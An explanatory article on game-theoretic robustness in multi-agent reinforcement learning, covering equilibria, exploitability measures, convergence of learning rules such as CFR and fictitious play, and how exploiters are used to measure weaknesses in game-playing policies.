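# Whether deep multi-agent reinforcement learning converges to strategies that exploiter agents cannot beat

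## Games, best responses and what makes a strategy robust

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other agents. Its best-known successes are in competitive games. Programs that learned chess or Go through self-play, playing against their own current or recent versions, are now far stronger than any human, but they can still be vulnerable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it won more than 97% of its games without playing Go well. Such an agent is called an exploiter. It trains against one particular opponent or group of opponents and need not be any good against others. The policy it trains to beat is called its victim. The question of whether deep reinforcement learning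 can arrive at a policy that no exploiter beats has an exact meaning in some games and a much vaguer one in others. The exact version requires a little game theory.

### Agents, policies and games

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), presents the learning problem as a loop. At each step the agent observes all or part of the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. This repeats until the game ends, and the agent tries to make its total reward as large as possible on average. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe. Game theorists call this a strategy. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to learn by trying actions and observing the results.

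Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network instead of a table with one entry per situation. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters a little after each batch of experience. The network can act in positions that never came up in training, which is necessary in a game as large as Go, but an adjustment that improves play in one position also changes play in others.

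With two agents, each agent's reward depends on what the other does. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so a single number describes the result for both. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, and so is rock-paper-scissors if a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

These games differ in what the players can see. In chess and Go, both players see the whole position. In poker, each player has private cards, and a policy can depend only on what its player has observed. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes the poker player's situation as a set of possible deals that differ only in the opponent's cards. The player cannot tell these deals apart and must use the same action probabilities in all of them. Rock-paper-scissors also has hidden information, because both players choose at once. Hidden information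 can make it necessary to randomise. Chess and Go have optimal policies that never randomise, but in rock-paper-scissors a player who does not randomise loses every game to an opponent who knows the policy. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) points out that some learning algorithms cannot represent a randomised policy.

### Best response, equilibrium and value

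A best response to a policy is a policy that earns as much as possible against it. A policy may have several best responses. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every policy earns 0 on average, so every policy is a best response.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. With two players, that means a pair of policies, each a best response to the other. In rock-paper-scissors the only such pair has both players choosing uniformly at random. A game may have many equilibria, but in a two-player zero-sum game all of them give the first player the same average result, the value of the game. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the first player's average return when the players use policies π₁ and π₂; the second player's is then −J. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that, for finite games,

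max over π₁ of min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of J(π₁, π₂) = v.

On the left, the first player announces a policy and the second gives the reply that is worst for the first. On the right, the second player announces first. The two values are equal, so neither player does worse by revealing its policy first.

Let π₁* and π₂* form an equilibrium of a zero-sum game with value v. Since π₂* is a best response to π₁*, no other opponent earns more against π₁* than π₂* does. Because the game is zero-sum, no opponent can push the first player's return below what it gets against π₂*, which is v. Hence J(π₁*, π₂) ≥ v for every π₂, whether the opponent is a beginner or an exploiter with unlimited computing power and a full copy of π₁*. Such an exploiter knows every probability in the policy, but not the outcome of the next random draw.

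Only the second step needs the zero-sum condition. Albrecht and colleagues give a coordination game in which both players earn 10 if they choose the same action and 0 if they do not. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but if one player switches to B, both earn 0. The switch harms the other player even though the one who switches gains nothing.

The guarantee is also more modest than "unbeatable" suggests. It ensures only that a player's average result is at least the value of the game, which can be bad for one seat. Rudolph and colleagues computed the values of several small games with hidden moves. In a version of noughts and crosses where the players do not see each other's marks, the value to the first player is about 0.67 a game. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a board-connection game, it is 1, so an optimal first player always wins. Even a perfect policy therefore loses every game from the second seat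 against a perfect opponent, and it breaks even only when results from both seats are averaged.

An equilibrium policy also does not necessarily exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) treat the equilibrium policy as a conservative answer that secures a tie, distinct from the ability to exploit a particular opponent.

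### Exploitability and its units

Few trained policies are exact equilibria, so the useful quantity is how far short they fall. Exploitability is the amount a best response gains against a policy, averaged over the two seats:

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ × [max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′)].

The first term is what the best possible first player earns against π₂. The second term, including its minus sign, is what the best possible second player earns against π₁. The two terms measure shortfalls from v in opposite directions, so v cancels out of the formula. Exploitability is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

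If a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent who always plays paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a game. Always playing rock would earn 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. No mix of the three can earn more than the best of them, so always playing paper is the best response. The game is symmetric, so if the policy plays both seats, the gain from switching to the best response is 0.3 in each. The gains sum to 0.6, and the exploitability is half that, 0.3.

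Papers report this quantity on different scales, sometimes under the same name. The sum without the half is the duality gap. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a widely used software library for games, calls it NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) calls the undivided sum "exploitability". *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) defines exploitability separately for each player and adds the two values to get the duality gap. A result of 0.6 in one paper may therefore be the same as 0.3 in another.

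Work on video games often uses a third scale. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on fighting games such as *Street Fighter*, reports the share of games that an exploiter wins. In a symmetric game, a best response scores at least 0.5 on this scale, because it can always do at least as well as a copy of the policy it faces. A learned exploiter may still score below 0.5 if its training fails to find a best response, so such a score is not evidence that the victim is robust. If a draw counts as half a win, a win rate p corresponds to an exploitability of 2p − 1 on the scale from −1 to +1.

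| Policy in both seats | Duality gap | Exploitability | Best response's win rate (draw = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% rock, 30% paper, 20% scissors | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Always rock | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

Researchers cannot compute an exact best response in large games (two-player no-limit poker has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points), so they have to estimate exploitability, usually by training an exploiter. These scales also don't measure how hard the winning reply is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is a far better player. For games like chess and Go, the effort an exploiter needs is therefore worth reporting next to its win rate.

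### Why a high rating is not enough

The usual evidence of strength is a record of wins, often summarized as an Elo rating. Elo gives each player one number and predicts the result of a match from the difference between the two players' numbers. A lead of 200 points means about a 76% chance of winning. This assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Games such as rock-paper-scissors are intransitive, meaning that they contain cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

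Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between parametrised agents, such as neural networks, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a fixed strength, and the result of a game is the difference between the two agents' strengths. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. A rating can record only the transitive part. Self-play also relies on the transitive part, because it counts a new version that beats the last one as progress, on the assumption that it also beats all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, the new version may lose to some of them.

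Cycles also occur outside toy games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites intransitive results among Go programs and in records of human chess. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, players use early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then deliberately win or lose according to a table fixed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle. No sensible player would adopt such strategies, but the paper also hypothesises more broadly that cycles are plentiful at middling skill and become rarer near the top. If so, very strong players should rarely lose to unusual opponents. The KataGo result suggests that superhuman play is not yet close enough to the top of the skill range for this to hold.

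A policy can thus beat every opponent it has met and still be highly exploitable. Suppose a test pool contains only rock players and scissors players. "Always rock" never loses in this pool and gets the highest rating, but its exploitability is 1, the worst possible, because paper always beats it. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that any apparent ranking may be part of a cycle whose other members nobody has yet seen. Training an exploiter is a way to search for those missing strategies.

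Ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. In a pool with one player each of rock, paper and scissors, all three have the same average result. If a second copy of scissors is added, rock moves to the top because it now beats two of its three opponents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) uses a similar example to show how averaging can produce a best player where there is none. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this sensitivity to copies among the defects of Elo.

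Elo is still useful. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that it often predicts real match results better than more elaborate models built to capture cycles. But predicting the next match against the usual opponents is an average-case task, and robustness concerns the worst case. In Leduc poker, a game small enough for exact calculation, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched it against a policy from an equilibrium-finding method. The agent lost 0.72 a game. But its duality gap was 4.78, so a best response would have won 2.39 a game from it, slightly more than from a player who picks actions at random. The equilibrium-style opponent did not target the agent's particular weaknesses, so the match result hid most of them.

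### Exploiters during training and after it

Some training methods include exploiters, which are agents that learn to beat the main agent while it learns to win in general. The main agent then learns from its losses to them. The question is whether this process converges, meaning that the policies settle down, and if so, to which policies.

To test a policy after training, researchers freeze it so that it no longer learns, then train a new exploiter against it. Because the frozen policy is a fixed part of the environment, the exploiter faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. An exploiter used during training has a harder task because its opponent keeps changing in response.

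Convergence implies robustness only if three conditions hold. The process must converge to an equilibrium, not just to a policy that the exploiters in the training run can no longer beat. Training must have run long enough to come close to that equilibrium. The convergence theorem must also apply to the policy that people deploy. Some theorems cover only the average of all policies produced during training, whereas deep reinforcement learning keeps the last network, as Savcı (2026) notes in *GARIP*. Conversely, surviving one new exploiter does not show that a policy is an equilibrium, because a better exploiter might have beaten it.

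In the *Street Fighter* experiments of Li and colleagues, agents with higher Elo ratings were not harder to exploit. One of the methods tested was league training, in which dedicated exploiters train alongside the main agents. Its best left-side agent reached a rating of 1682, against 1082 for the best left-side agent from a method that trained two learners against each other. The researchers then froze the highest-rated agents and trained new exploiters against them. These exploiters won 94% of games against the league agent and 96% against the other, a difference within the spread across the three training runs. On the right side, the league agent again had the higher rating, 1503 to 1164, but did slightly worse against exploiters, which won 94% of games against it and 91% against the other agent. Human players could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by playing defensively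 and using some well-timed low kicks.

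## What exact learning rules are proved to converge to

The *Street Fighter* agents' losses to exploiters don't show whether the weakness came from the neural networks or from the learning rule. Theorists can separate the two by studying games small enough to store every policy as a table and compute every payoff exactly, so that any failure to converge is due to the learning rule. Several simple rules reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but usually only the average of all the policies used during training converges, and the current policy can remain maximally exploitable.

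### Two learners in matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player chooses heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's average return is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The only equilibrium is p = q = ½.

Suppose each player follows its own gradient, which means that it shifts its probability in the direction that raises its own return, in proportion to the slope. The slope is 4(q − ½) for the first player and −4(p − ½) for the second. With a step size of 1/8, both players update at once:

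p ← p + ½(q − ½)  and  q ← q − ½(p − ½).

Suppose the players start at p = 0.7 and q = 0.5. The first player cannot gain by changing p when q is 0.5, so p stays at 0.7. The second player wants to mismatch an opponent who favours heads, so q falls to 0.4. The first player then gains by shifting towards tails, and the next pairs are (0.65, 0.30), (0.55, 0.225) and (0.41, 0.20). The squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.25 at every step, because the cross terms cancel when the two updates are squared and added.

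Eventually the update pushes a probability past 0 or 1. In the version of gradient descent that Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, analyse, the player then plays the nearest permitted probability but keeps the running total. Continuing the example under that rule gives these values:

| Round | p | q | Exploitability of current policies | Exploitability of average policies |
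|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

By round 100 neither player randomises at all, and a best response wins every game against either of them. Their average policies, however, are close to 50/50, which follows from the update rule. Each round moves the first player's running total by half of the second player's deviation from ½, so the second player's average deviation after T rounds is twice the net movement of that total divided by T. The totals spiral outwards, but each lap widens the spiral by only a constant amount and takes time proportional to its width. The width therefore grows as √T, and the average error shrinks as 1/√T.

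Bailey and Piliouras prove that this holds for every fixed step size in zero-sum games with two actions per player and a single equilibrium that uses both actions. They also prove that, from any starting point other than the equilibrium, both players randomise in only finitely many rounds.

Multiplicative weights, another standard rule, behaves in much the same way. It multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that it moves away from any equilibrium that uses all the actions, even if the step sizes decrease over time.

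Taking infinitely small steps doesn't make these methods converge either. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules that includes continuous-time versions of both methods. In games with a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. In matching pennies, the players' strategies move in circles. The paper shows that these rules can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

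Stopping the spiral therefore takes a different learning rule, not just smaller steps. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) prove in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that an "optimistic" form of multiplicative weights converges in its last iterate, meaning the final policy alone. Some regularised methods discussed later do the same.

### Regret, and why the average converges

The usual proof that average policies converge rests on regret. A player's regret after T rounds is the difference between what the best single policy would have earned against the opponent's actual sequence of play and what the player did earn. Write π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ for the policies in round t, and J for the first player's average return, as before. The two regrets are

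R₁ = max over π₁ of Σ J(π₁, π₂ᵗ) − Σ J(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ),

R₂ = Σ J(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ) − min over π₂ of Σ J(π₁ᵗ, π₂).

The sums run over all T rounds. When the two lines are added, the actual earnings cancel, because one player's gains are the other's losses:

R₁ + R₂ = max over π₁ of Σ J(π₁, π₂ᵗ) − min over π₂ of Σ J(π₁ᵗ, π₂).

Now divide by T. Facing π₂¹, then π₂², and so on up to π₂ᵀ earns a fixed policy the same average return as facing their mixture, the average policy π̄₂, every time. The same holds for the other player. Hence

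(R₁ + R₂)/T = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π̄₂) − min over π₂ of J(π̄₁, π₂).

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the average policies. The gap is at most the sum of any upper bounds on the two regrets, divided by the number of rounds T. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the gap goes to zero. In the matching-pennies run, the two regrets add up to about 15 after 100 rounds and 44 after 1,000. The sum roughly triples while the number of rounds grows tenfold, which is consistent with √T growth.

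The derivation places no condition on the policies of any single round, so they may cycle forever. As Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out, a regret bound does not show whether a process settles down or cycles. The cancellation requires two players with opposed interests, and the guarantee does not extend to three players.

The players must still keep their regret low. Gradient and multiplicative-weights methods can hold regret to order √T over T rounds against any opponent if the step size shrinks at the right rate or is chosen in advance for a known T. With a step size fixed regardless of T, the general guarantee is only an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to the step size. The exact convergence in matching pennies is stronger than this guarantee.

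### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In a game with hidden information, a policy specifies action probabilities at every information set, which is a group of positions that the player cannot tell apart. The rules above can be applied by treating each complete plan of play as a single action, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced a way to handle each information set separately.

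In counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), two players play each other repeatedly. After each round, CFR computes, for every action at every information set, how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there and otherwise keeping its current policy. It weights this difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead play to that point if the player were trying to get there, which is the assumption that "counterfactual" refers to. It then adds the result to a running total for the action. In the next round, the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. If three actions have totals of 3, 1 and −2, their next probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If no total is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

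Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. Keeping every local regret low is thus enough. For a player with |I| information sets, at most |A| actions at each and payoffs that span a range Δ, the average regret after T rounds is at most

Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T.

By the argument above, the average policies approach equilibrium at a rate of at least 1/√T.

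The average at each information set must weight each policy's action probabilities by how likely that policy is to reach it. Suppose one policy always enters a certain position and then plays heads, while another enters it 10% of the time and then plays tails. If the two have equal weight overall, the correct average plays heads there with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%. The guarantee doesn't cover a simple average of the two policies' action probabilities at that position, which would give 50%.

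Zinkevich and colleagues applied the method to a simplified form of two-player limit Texas Hold'em, in which similar hands share one policy. The simplified game had about 1.65 × 10¹² states and 57 million information sets. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the average policy was exploitable within that game by 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds. The general bound gives no useful guarantee at this scale because it is more than a thousand times the payoff range, although the researchers also derive a tighter bound for poker. The low exploitability was therefore measured rather than predicted by the general theorem, and it does not rule out larger losses to an opponent who uses distinctions that the simplification removed.

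Later versions of CFR converge faster. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero and gives later rounds more weight in the average strategy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an observed convergence rate of about 1/T for CFR+, compared with a proved rate of 1/√T for the original method.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, is older and simpler. In each round, each player plays a best response to how often the opponent has chosen each action. The output is each player's action frequencies, which serve as its average policy. Of all the exact rules, fictitious play most resembles training against exploiters, because each new action exploits the opponent's past play as much as possible. Double oracle, which builds populations of policies, also adds best responses but weights them differently.

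*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) traces fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors. Each action's score is its total payoff against the opponent's past actions. Because the game is symmetric, if both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they always choose the same action.

All scores start at zero, and both players choose rock. The scores for rock, paper and scissors are then 0, 1 and −1, so both switch to paper. After three rounds of paper the scores are −3, 1 and 2, so both switch to scissors. After five rounds of scissors they are 2, −4 and 2, and both return to rock under the tie rule. The next runs last 7, 9 and 11 rounds, and each later run is two rounds longer than the one before.

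The exploitability of the frequencies is the leading score divided by the number of rounds. After 9 rounds it is 2/9, or 0.22. After 900 rounds the leading score is 20, so the exploitability is 0.022, and the players have chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. These frequencies are close to equal, but each player has just chosen scissors 59 times in a row, and an opponent who responded only to the current action would win every game.

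Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to the set of equilibria in every finite two-player zero-sum game, however the players break ties. Her proof works by removing one action at a time, and Shapiro used it in 1958 to derive an upper bound on the duality gap. If one player has m actions and the other has n, the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, and if the constant factor is 1, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after 10³⁶ rounds.

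In rock-paper-scissors the gap falls as t^(−1/2), far faster than the bound guarantees. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this rate holds in every game. Equivalently, two fictitious players would always have a combined regret of order √t. This is not obvious, because the regret of fictitious play can grow in proportion to t against an arbitrary opponent. But the conjecture had good support, since methods designed to keep regret low achieve the same rate, and an idealised continuous-time version of fictitious play converges faster, at 1/t.

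### How Karlin's conjecture fell

The conjecture stood for 55 years until Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted the version that lets players break ties arbitrarily. In their game, both players choose one of n actions, and the first player earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Ties are frequent, and when each is resolved in the least helpful way, the gap shrinks only at the rate t^(−1/n). The construction is recursive, with slow runs of the two-action game placed inside the three-action game, and so on.

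This left open the weaker and more natural version, in which players follow a fixed tie rule or never face a tie. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that a fixed priority order restores the t^(−1/2) rate in the game that Daskalakis and Pan had used, so the counterexample seemed to depend on adversarial tie-breaking.

Wang then built a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round, and the gap still falls only as t^(−1/3). Nine of the actions form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting scores. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the leading score rises more and more slowly. In Wang's game, play moves to another copy before the slowdown has much effect, and the links between the copies undo earlier progress, so each visit starts afresh. The kth visit lasts about k² rounds and raises the leading score by about k.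 After k visits, the leading score is of order k² and the number of rounds, t, is of order k³. The gap is proportional to their ratio, so it is of order 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) shows that convergence can be slower than t^(−1/3). For every whole number k ≥ 2, it constructs a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k). Both players start with a prescribed action, and from then on each has exactly one best response in every round, so the tie-breaking rule makes no difference.

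The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and builds each game from the one before. Going from k to k + 1 adds 2k + 3 actions. One of them becomes the best response when a long stretch of play in the smaller game ends. The others then restore the relative scores so that another long stretch can begin. The proof was developed with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and verified in the proof checker Lean.

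The next table shows what these rates mean in practice, taking the constant in front as 1. The real constants depend on the game.

| k | Actions per player | Rate of the duality gap | Rounds to reach a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |

No single positive exponent therefore works for all games. Fictitious play still converges in each of these games, as Robinson's theorem guarantees, but convergence alone gives no useful limit on how long training has to run.

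These games are built to be hard, and there is little reason to think that typical games are like them. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations on games with random payoffs were consistent with Karlin's rate. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves the rate for a class of games when both players start in the same way. Nobody has a general description of the games in which it holds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) instead changes the rule, letting the algorithm choose how far to move towards the best response in each round, and proves a rate of 1/T with a constant that depends on the game.

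Fictitious play also assumes that players know the payoffs and can see what the opponent does. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) gives bounds for a smoothed version of best-response learning with and without this information. When players know the payoffs and see each other's policies, about 1/ε² rounds are enough to bring the gap down to ε. When they see only their own payoffs, as a typical reinforcement learning agent does, the proved bound is slightly worse than 1/ε⁸. For a gap of 0.01, the bounds are about 10⁴ rounds with the information and more than 10¹⁶ without it. The second figure is an upper bound, so actual learning may be much faster.

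### Converging to a set without settling on a point

Robinson's theorem concerns the distance to the set of equilibria, so if a game has many equilibria, the frequencies could approach the set and keep drifting along it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in some games they must keep drifting.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that one player's frequencies do not converge to any single policy, however ties are broken, if three conditions hold. First, that player's equilibrium policies fill a region of positive volume in the space of its policies, and each of them uses all of the player's actions. Second, the player's starting frequencies lie outside that region, which is automatically true if it starts with no history. Third, neither player has an action that is always worse than some alternative, though such actions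 can usually be removed first.

Moon's simplest example has two rows and three columns. The first player's payoffs are 1, 0 and ¼ in the top row and 0, 1 and ¼ in the bottom row. The second player can hold the first to ¼ by choosing the third column. The first player can secure ¼ by playing the top row with any probability from ¼ to ¾, so all of these are equilibrium policies.

While the first player's frequency is strictly inside that range, the second player chooses the third column. That column has the same payoff in both rows, so it does not change which row looks better to the first player, who keeps choosing the same row until the frequency leaves the range. The second player switches columns only then, which leads the first player to switch rows. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, the frequency kept swinging between about ¼ and ¾.

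A player's action frequencies can keep changing without making the player exploitable, because their distance from the set of equilibria still goes to zero, and so does the amount that any exploiter can win. In a game with a single equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors, the frequencies converge to it. A policy that keeps changing may already be safe, so exploitability is a better stopping test than whether the policy has stopped changing.

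### Deploying an average as one network

An average policy is easy to store when each policy is a table. It's harder with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their policies. Deploying only the last network avoids this problem but gives up the convergence guarantee. Steinberger (2019) notes in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that the current policy typically does not converge in the original CFR, and that in CFR+ it often converges in practice but has not been proved to.

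One solution is to train an extra network to imitate the average of the policies used during training. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) does this with Deep CFR, which replaces the tables of regrets with networks that estimate them. Deep CFR stores samples of the policies as it trains, gives more weight to those from later rounds, and fits a separate policy network to them at the end.

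Errors then enter through the networks that estimate regret and through the imitation. Brown and colleagues prove that, with enough stored data, average regret eventually falls below a level proportional to the square root of the estimation error. More rounds of training do not remove this remainder. Steinberger proves that, with a limited store of samples, even a perfect learner may fail to reproduce the average.

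Steinberger's alternative is to keep the network from every round, draw one at random at the start of each game, and use it until the game ends. This reproduces the average exactly, including the weighting by how often each policy reaches a position, because a policy that rarely reaches a position is rarely the one in use there. Drawing a new network at every move would lose that weighting. In Leduc poker, the small test game from the previous section, drawing one network per game reached lower exploitability than Deep CFR with its extra network.

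The draw also has to be fresh and secret in every game, because an opponent who knew which network was in use could exploit that network, however safe the mixture is.

These experiments needed little storage. Each network had fewer than 100,000 parameters and took up less than 400 kilobytes, so 25,000 of them would fit in 10 gigabytes. With networks a thousand times larger, the same collection would need 10 terabytes.

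## How exploitability is measured in large games

Errors in a neural network's estimates can leave a policy far from the equilibrium that the exact learning rule would reach. No theorem gives the size of this gap for a particular trained network, so researchers have to measure it. They can now measure it exactly in games with tens of millions of information sets. In larger games, they build an exploiter and measure how much it wins against the policy.

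### Exact computation

Once the victim's strategy is fixed, its moves have known probabilities, so a program can compute a best response in one pass through the game tree, which contains every possible course of play. On the way down, the program multiplies the probabilities of the victim's actions and of chance events to get a weight for each position. Then it works back up from the final positions, picking the exploiter's best action at each decision. In chess, that is the best move in each position. In poker, the exploiter must use one action for a whole information set, so the program adds up each action's weighted results over all the positions in the set and picks the action with the highest total.

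Suppose the deck has only an ace, a king and a queen. Each player puts 1 unit in the pot and gets one card, and the exploiter holds the king. The victim bets 1 more unit with every ace and with half its queens, so it bets with an ace with probability ½ and with a queen with probability ¼. Folding to a bet loses 1 in both cases, for a weighted total of −0.75. Calling loses 2 to the ace and wins 2 from the queen, for a total of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the best response calls. If the victim bluffed with only a third of its queens, both totals would be −⅔, and calling would do no better than folding.

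The pass takes more time and memory as the tree grows. On a server with 256 gigabytes of memory, the general routine in OpenSpiel took 527 seconds for a version of Liar's Dice, a bidding game, in which each player has two four-sided dice. With five-sided dice, it ran out of memory. Code by Rudolph and colleagues took 0.45 seconds with four-sided dice and 11 seconds with five-sided dice.

The newer code uses the sequence form, which describes a player's policy as a vector with one entry for each sequence of that player's own observations and actions. Each entry is the product of the probabilities of the actions in its sequence. If x and y are the two players' vectors, the first player's average return is xᵀAy, where the matrix A holds the payoffs weighted by chance. Multiplying A by y gives the value of each of the first player's sequences against this opponent, and a backward pass over the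 first player's information sets then picks the best sequences. The sequence form is about a thousand times more compact than the tree. The code generates the entries of A as it needs them instead of storing them, and splits the work among processor cores.

Rudolph and colleagues chose five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. Measuring exploitability exactly in these games takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware. Their size matters because an agent has to play well in situations it has never seen, whereas an agent learning Leduc meets the same few situations repeatedly.

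Poker researchers have computed exact best responses in two-player limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. The same computation is far too large for no-limit hold'em and for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points.

### What an exploiter's winnings prove

Let β₁ and β₂ be two exploiters, one for each seat, obtained by any method whatever. Neither can do better than a best response, so

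J(β₁, π₂) ≤ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂)  and  J(π₁, β₂) ≥ min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′).

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving gives

½ × [J(β₁, π₂) − J(π₁, β₂)] ≤ exploitability(π₁, π₂).

The left-hand side is what the exploiters win on average over the two seats. It is a lower bound on exploitability no matter how the exploiters were trained. If they win 0.3 a game, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.3, but if they win nothing, it could be anything from zero to the maximum. A failed attack is therefore evidence of low exploitability only to the extent that there are other reasons to think the exploiters come close to a best response.

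A test of exploitability has to count the exploiter's results from both seats. In 3×3 Dark Hex, for example, the first player can always win, so winning every game from the first seat is no evidence that the victim is exploitable. If the value of the game is known, researchers can instead test from one seat and measure how much the exploiter wins above that value.

The bound applies to the exploiter's true average, which researchers estimate from a sample of games. Suppose an exploiter plays 1,000 games, half from each seat, and wins 520 with no draws. The standard error of the win rate is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 55%. Because the interval includes 50%, an even match, the result does not establish a weakness. On the exploitability scale from −1 to +1, the estimate is 0.04 and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.10. At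 the same win rate, excluding an even match would take about 2,400 games.

Choosing the best of several exploiters biases the measured win rate upward. If 20 exploiters are all exactly even with the victim and each plays 1,000 games, the luckiest will typically win about 53%. Measuring the chosen exploiter again on fresh games removes this bias.

### Local best response in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), a hand-written exploiter that needs no training. LBR keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the victim might hold. After each of the victim's actions, it multiplies every hand's probability by how often the victim would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. In the three-card example above, after a bet, the ace would have probability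 ⅔ and the queen ⅓.

LBR chooses its action by looking one step ahead. For each bet it considers, it calculates how often the victim would fold. If the victim does not fold, LBR assumes that nobody bets again and calculates its chance of having the better hand over all possible remaining cards. LBR therefore needs the victim's action probabilities for every hand the victim could hold, and its rule for judging the rest of the game makes sense only in poker.

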